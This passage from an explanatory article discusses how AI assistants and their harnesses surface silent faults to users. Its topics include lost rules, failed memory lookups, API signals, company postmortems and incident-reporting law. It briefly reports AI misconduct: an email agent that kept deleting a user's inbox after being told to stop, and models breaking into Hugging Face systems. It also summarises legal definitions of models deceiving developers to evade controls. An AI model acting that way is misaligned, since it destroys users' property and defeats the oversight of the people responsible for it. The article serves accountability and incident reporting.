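| Timed-out payment | "Your bank didn't confirm the $240 payment to Northside Plumbing. It may have gone through, so don't pay again yet. Check your recent transactions first. The assistant won't retry." |

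The compaction notice lists the rules because often only the user can tell that one is missing. A harness that pins rules already has the list. The memory notice can't mention penicillin, because the harness never received that note, but it can name the kinds of facts that matter for a question about medicine. The payment notice avoids the word "failed" because it could prompt the user to pay again.

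The harness should display these notices itself. If it only passes a warning to the model, the warning may never reach the user. Dip and colleagues found that models often reported a bad count even after a warning.

### When to interrupt

An interruption makes the user respond before the assistant continues. It is worth the annoyance when the assistant is about to do something that is hard to undo and the fault affects that action. Examples are the uncertain payment and a compaction that lost the rule against deletion just before a clean-up. If the compaction kept every rule, a line in the conversation is enough. If a search timed out and then worked on the second try, an entry in the harness's log is enough. A log entry is also enough for a failed memory lookup when the user wants a sentence corrected, but not when the user asks about a dose.

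Sometimes the operator discovers a fault after the user has left. Suppose an assistant reported a revenue total based on half a table, and an engineer notices the next day. A banner in a new chat might never reach the person who used the figure. The operator should send a message that identifies the answer, explains what was wrong with it and gives the correct total if known.

### Ignored warnings

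One argument for telling users about every fault is that they know things nobody else does, such as which rule mattered most. Users also helped find several of the faults in Claude and Codex. A company that decides for itself which faults are minor has an incentive to classify most of them that way.

The argument against such notices is that people stop reading warnings that appear too often. In a 2017 study of alert fatigue, Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Notices from an unreliable detector would be worse, because most of them could be false.

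Warnings can work, though. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million browser security warnings. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings. They continued past a third of the warnings about a site's security certificate in Firefox, and 70% in Chrome. The two browsers have different users and handle repeat visits differently, but the gap suggests that a warning's design matters as well as the danger.

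The wording of a notice matters too. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. A notice about a missing memory might work better because it gives the user something more specific to act on, but the study tested only expressions of doubt about an answer.

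An operator can satisfy most of the arguments for openness without constantly interrupting users by keeping a log they can open that records every cut, failed lookup and change of model. Few people would read it, but one who did could warn the others, as the Codex subscriber did after finding the wrong model's name in detailed logs.

### What the model should admit

The leading labs' published rules for their models support admitting failures. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the standards of a good professional include being honest about what you did and didn't do, and about your mistakes. It also rules out giving a weaker result while pretending otherwise. OpenAI's Model Spec says the model should be open about what it knows, how confident it is and what it does, especially when it does something the user might not expect.

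Under either document, an assistant that receives a timeout should report it and not invent a result. An operator may have good reasons to keep its internal systems confidential, but the assistant can still tell the user that it can't access their notes, without explaining why.

These rules help when a fault leaves signs the model can see. They can't make a model report a fault it has no sign of, such as a deleted message or a plausible but wrong count. In those cases, even an honest model can give a false account of what happened, and only the harness or the provider can correct it.

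### Signals for developers

A harness can notify the user of a change on the provider's servers only if the provider reports it. The table lists the main signals described in Anthropic's and OpenAI's developer documentation.

| Event | Signal | What the signal leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's server drops old messages | The truncation setting and the number of input tokens | Whether it dropped anything, and what |
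| Anthropic's server clears tool results or reasoning | `applied_edits`, with counts of what it cleared | Whether the cleared text included a rule |
| Anthropic's server compacts the history | A `compaction` block containing the summary | Which rules the summary omits |
| OpenAI's server compacts the history | An encrypted `compaction` item | Everything in the summary |
| The reply reaches a length limit | Anthropic: a `stop_reason` such as `max_tokens` or `model_context_window_exceeded`; OpenAI: the status `incomplete` and a reason | What the rest of the reply would have contained |
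| A safety check blocks a request to Claude | The `stop_reason` `refusal`, with a success code | A conventional error for the harness to catch |
| A different model answers | The `model` field, and a marker when Anthropic's servers switch models | Faults on servers that run the right model |

The most serious gap is in OpenAI's truncation, which doesn't list the messages it removes. With that list, a harness could check whether any contained rules. A token count only suggests that something is gone. Providers also use different names for similar events, so a harness that works with several providers' models needs separate code for each provider.

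The harness can also tell the model when a tool call has failed. In Anthropic's interface, it does this by setting `is_error` on the result, so that a timeout doesn't look like an empty result.

During the Claude Code bug that cleared reasoning on every turn, the harness was sending a setting called `clear_thinking_20251015` with an instruction to keep one block, according to Anthropic. The server applied the setting as sent, and Anthropic reported that the API was not affected. The API also returns a record of each clearing, but the record is useful only if someone monitors it. An alarm for sessions that cleared reasoning on several turns in a row could have exposed the bug without any test of answer quality. Anthropic's account doesn't mention whether Claude Code monitored that record.

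### What companies tell the public

Public accounts of these faults range from a few sentences to a full postmortem, a company's explanation of an incident after it is over. The table compares Anthropic's postmortem on Claude Code with OpenAI's status updates on the missing ChatGPT memories.

| Information | Claude Code, April 2026 | ChatGPT memories, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When the fault began and ended | Dates for each of three changes | An "incident window", with no times in the text |
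| What it affected | Claude Code, the Agent SDK and Cowork, with model names | Memories from before the incident and some created during it |
| Number of people affected | Not given | Not given |
| Cause | Explained | Identified but not described |
| Why tests missed it | Explained | Not given |
| How users can tell if it affected them | Possible to work out from the dates and the idle hour | A warning about gaps in new memories |
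| What work or answers to recheck | Not given | Not given |
| Remedy | Fixes, with version numbers for two of them, and a reset of all subscribers' usage limits | Restoration of memories |

Anthropic's account is much more useful to other developers, who can check their own software for the same mistakes, than to users whose work may have been affected. Someone who merged code from a session that had been idle for an hour in early April can work out that the bug probably affected the session, but Anthropic gives them no advice on whether to review the code. Resetting usage limits compensates users for lost usage but doesn't repair faulty work.

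The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models offers a starting point for a standard report. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the code must report the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and the corrective action. For a silent fault, a public report should also cover:

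- what the model received and what it should have received
- the shares of both requests and conversations affected, since sticky routing can make these very different
- the dates when the fault began, when users first complained and when the company confirmed it
- how users can identify affected sessions, and which answers or actions they should check
- which tests or alarms missed the fault

A company may not know all of this in the first week, but it can publish an incomplete report and mark what is missing. This is more helpful than a notice that the incident is "resolved".

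### When a company must report to a regulator

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The definition, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers failures that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers must usually report within 15 days of learning of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of people's rights under EU law.

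The reporting duty in Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its list of new dates doesn't include Article 73, but the postponed rules include the ones that classify a system as high-risk, so the reporting duty appears not to cover any system until those rules take effect. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, also includes incident reporting among the delayed duties.

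Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025). The National Law Review confirms that the postponement did not affect the rules for these models. Under the code of practice, providers send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

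California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to companies that train "frontier" models, those that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. An operator that builds an assistant on someone else's model has no reporting duty under either law. The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- access to or theft of model weights that results in death or injury
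- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

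New York uses the same definitions, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026). The main difference is the deadline. California allows 15 days from discovery. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. Both states require disclosure within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

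### An inbox deletion and a memory loss

The table applies these rules to Summer Yue's inbox and to the missing ChatGPT memories, as though each rule were already in force.

| Rule | Inbox deletion | Memory loss |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No; tidying email is not a listed high-risk use | No, for a general chatbot |
| EU duty for general-purpose models | Very unlikely; the harm was too small | Not for the loss alone; possibly if someone came to serious harm |
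| California's SB 53 | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No |

The OECD's incident monitor classifies the deletion as harm to property, but that label is AI-generated and has no legal force. EU law requires the harm to be serious. The American laws come closer to covering the deletion, because an agent that keeps deleting emails after its user tells it to stop could be said to evade the user's control. They also count intangible property, which might include emails. But the damage would have to exceed $1 billion, which means more than a million lost inboxes in one incident if each were worth $1,000.

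The memory case is harder if someone is hurt. Suppose the assistant gives the patient with the penicillin allergy a dose of amoxicillin because a lookup failed, and the patient ends up in intensive care. This is serious harm to health, and the EU definition includes indirect causes. It is less clear whether a model provider's duty covers a fault in a separate memory store. If the assistant were a medical device, Article 73 would require a report only for breaches of fundamental rights, because medical-device law has its own system for reporting injuries.

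Under the California and New York laws, the patient's injury could count only as a "loss of control", a term that neither law defines and that probably doesn't cover a failed lookup. Even a hundred such injuries couldn't count as a catastrophic risk, because a missing allergy note isn't one of the listed kinds of conduct. Both laws also exclude harm caused by a model together with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it, so a company could argue that many infrastructure faults fall outside the law.

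Data protection law might apply where the AI laws don't. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a security failure that leads to the accidental loss of personal data is a breach. The company must notify the authorities within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. OpenAI never published the cause of the memory loss, so outsiders can't tell whether it counted as a breach.

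### Reports that depend on the company's own records

Under Article 73, a provider's duty to report begins once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and the deadline depends on when it learns of the incident. With a silent fault, the provider may have no record that connects the hospital patient to a lookup that timed out. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission recognizes that such evidence is easily lost or overwritten and wants providers to keep records before anything goes wrong. Article 73 also requires a provider to tell the authorities before it alters the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. An engineer who patches a memory service and discards the old logs could break that rule.

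The reporting thresholds are uncertain even for much more serious events. Herbosch and Bastians argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026) that OpenAI had to report the July 2026 incident in which its models broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, but that future incidents may not be reportable.

Regulators can also question companies without waiting for a report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies declare about themselves.

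Members of the public can report critical safety incidents in California, and New York's law provides for the same. They are unlikely to learn much from companies' reports, which both states exempt from public-records requests. California will publish anonymized annual summaries from 2027 and New York from 2028. Neither state's summaries would include faults like the two in the table, so the public will still depend on postmortems and status pages to learn about them.
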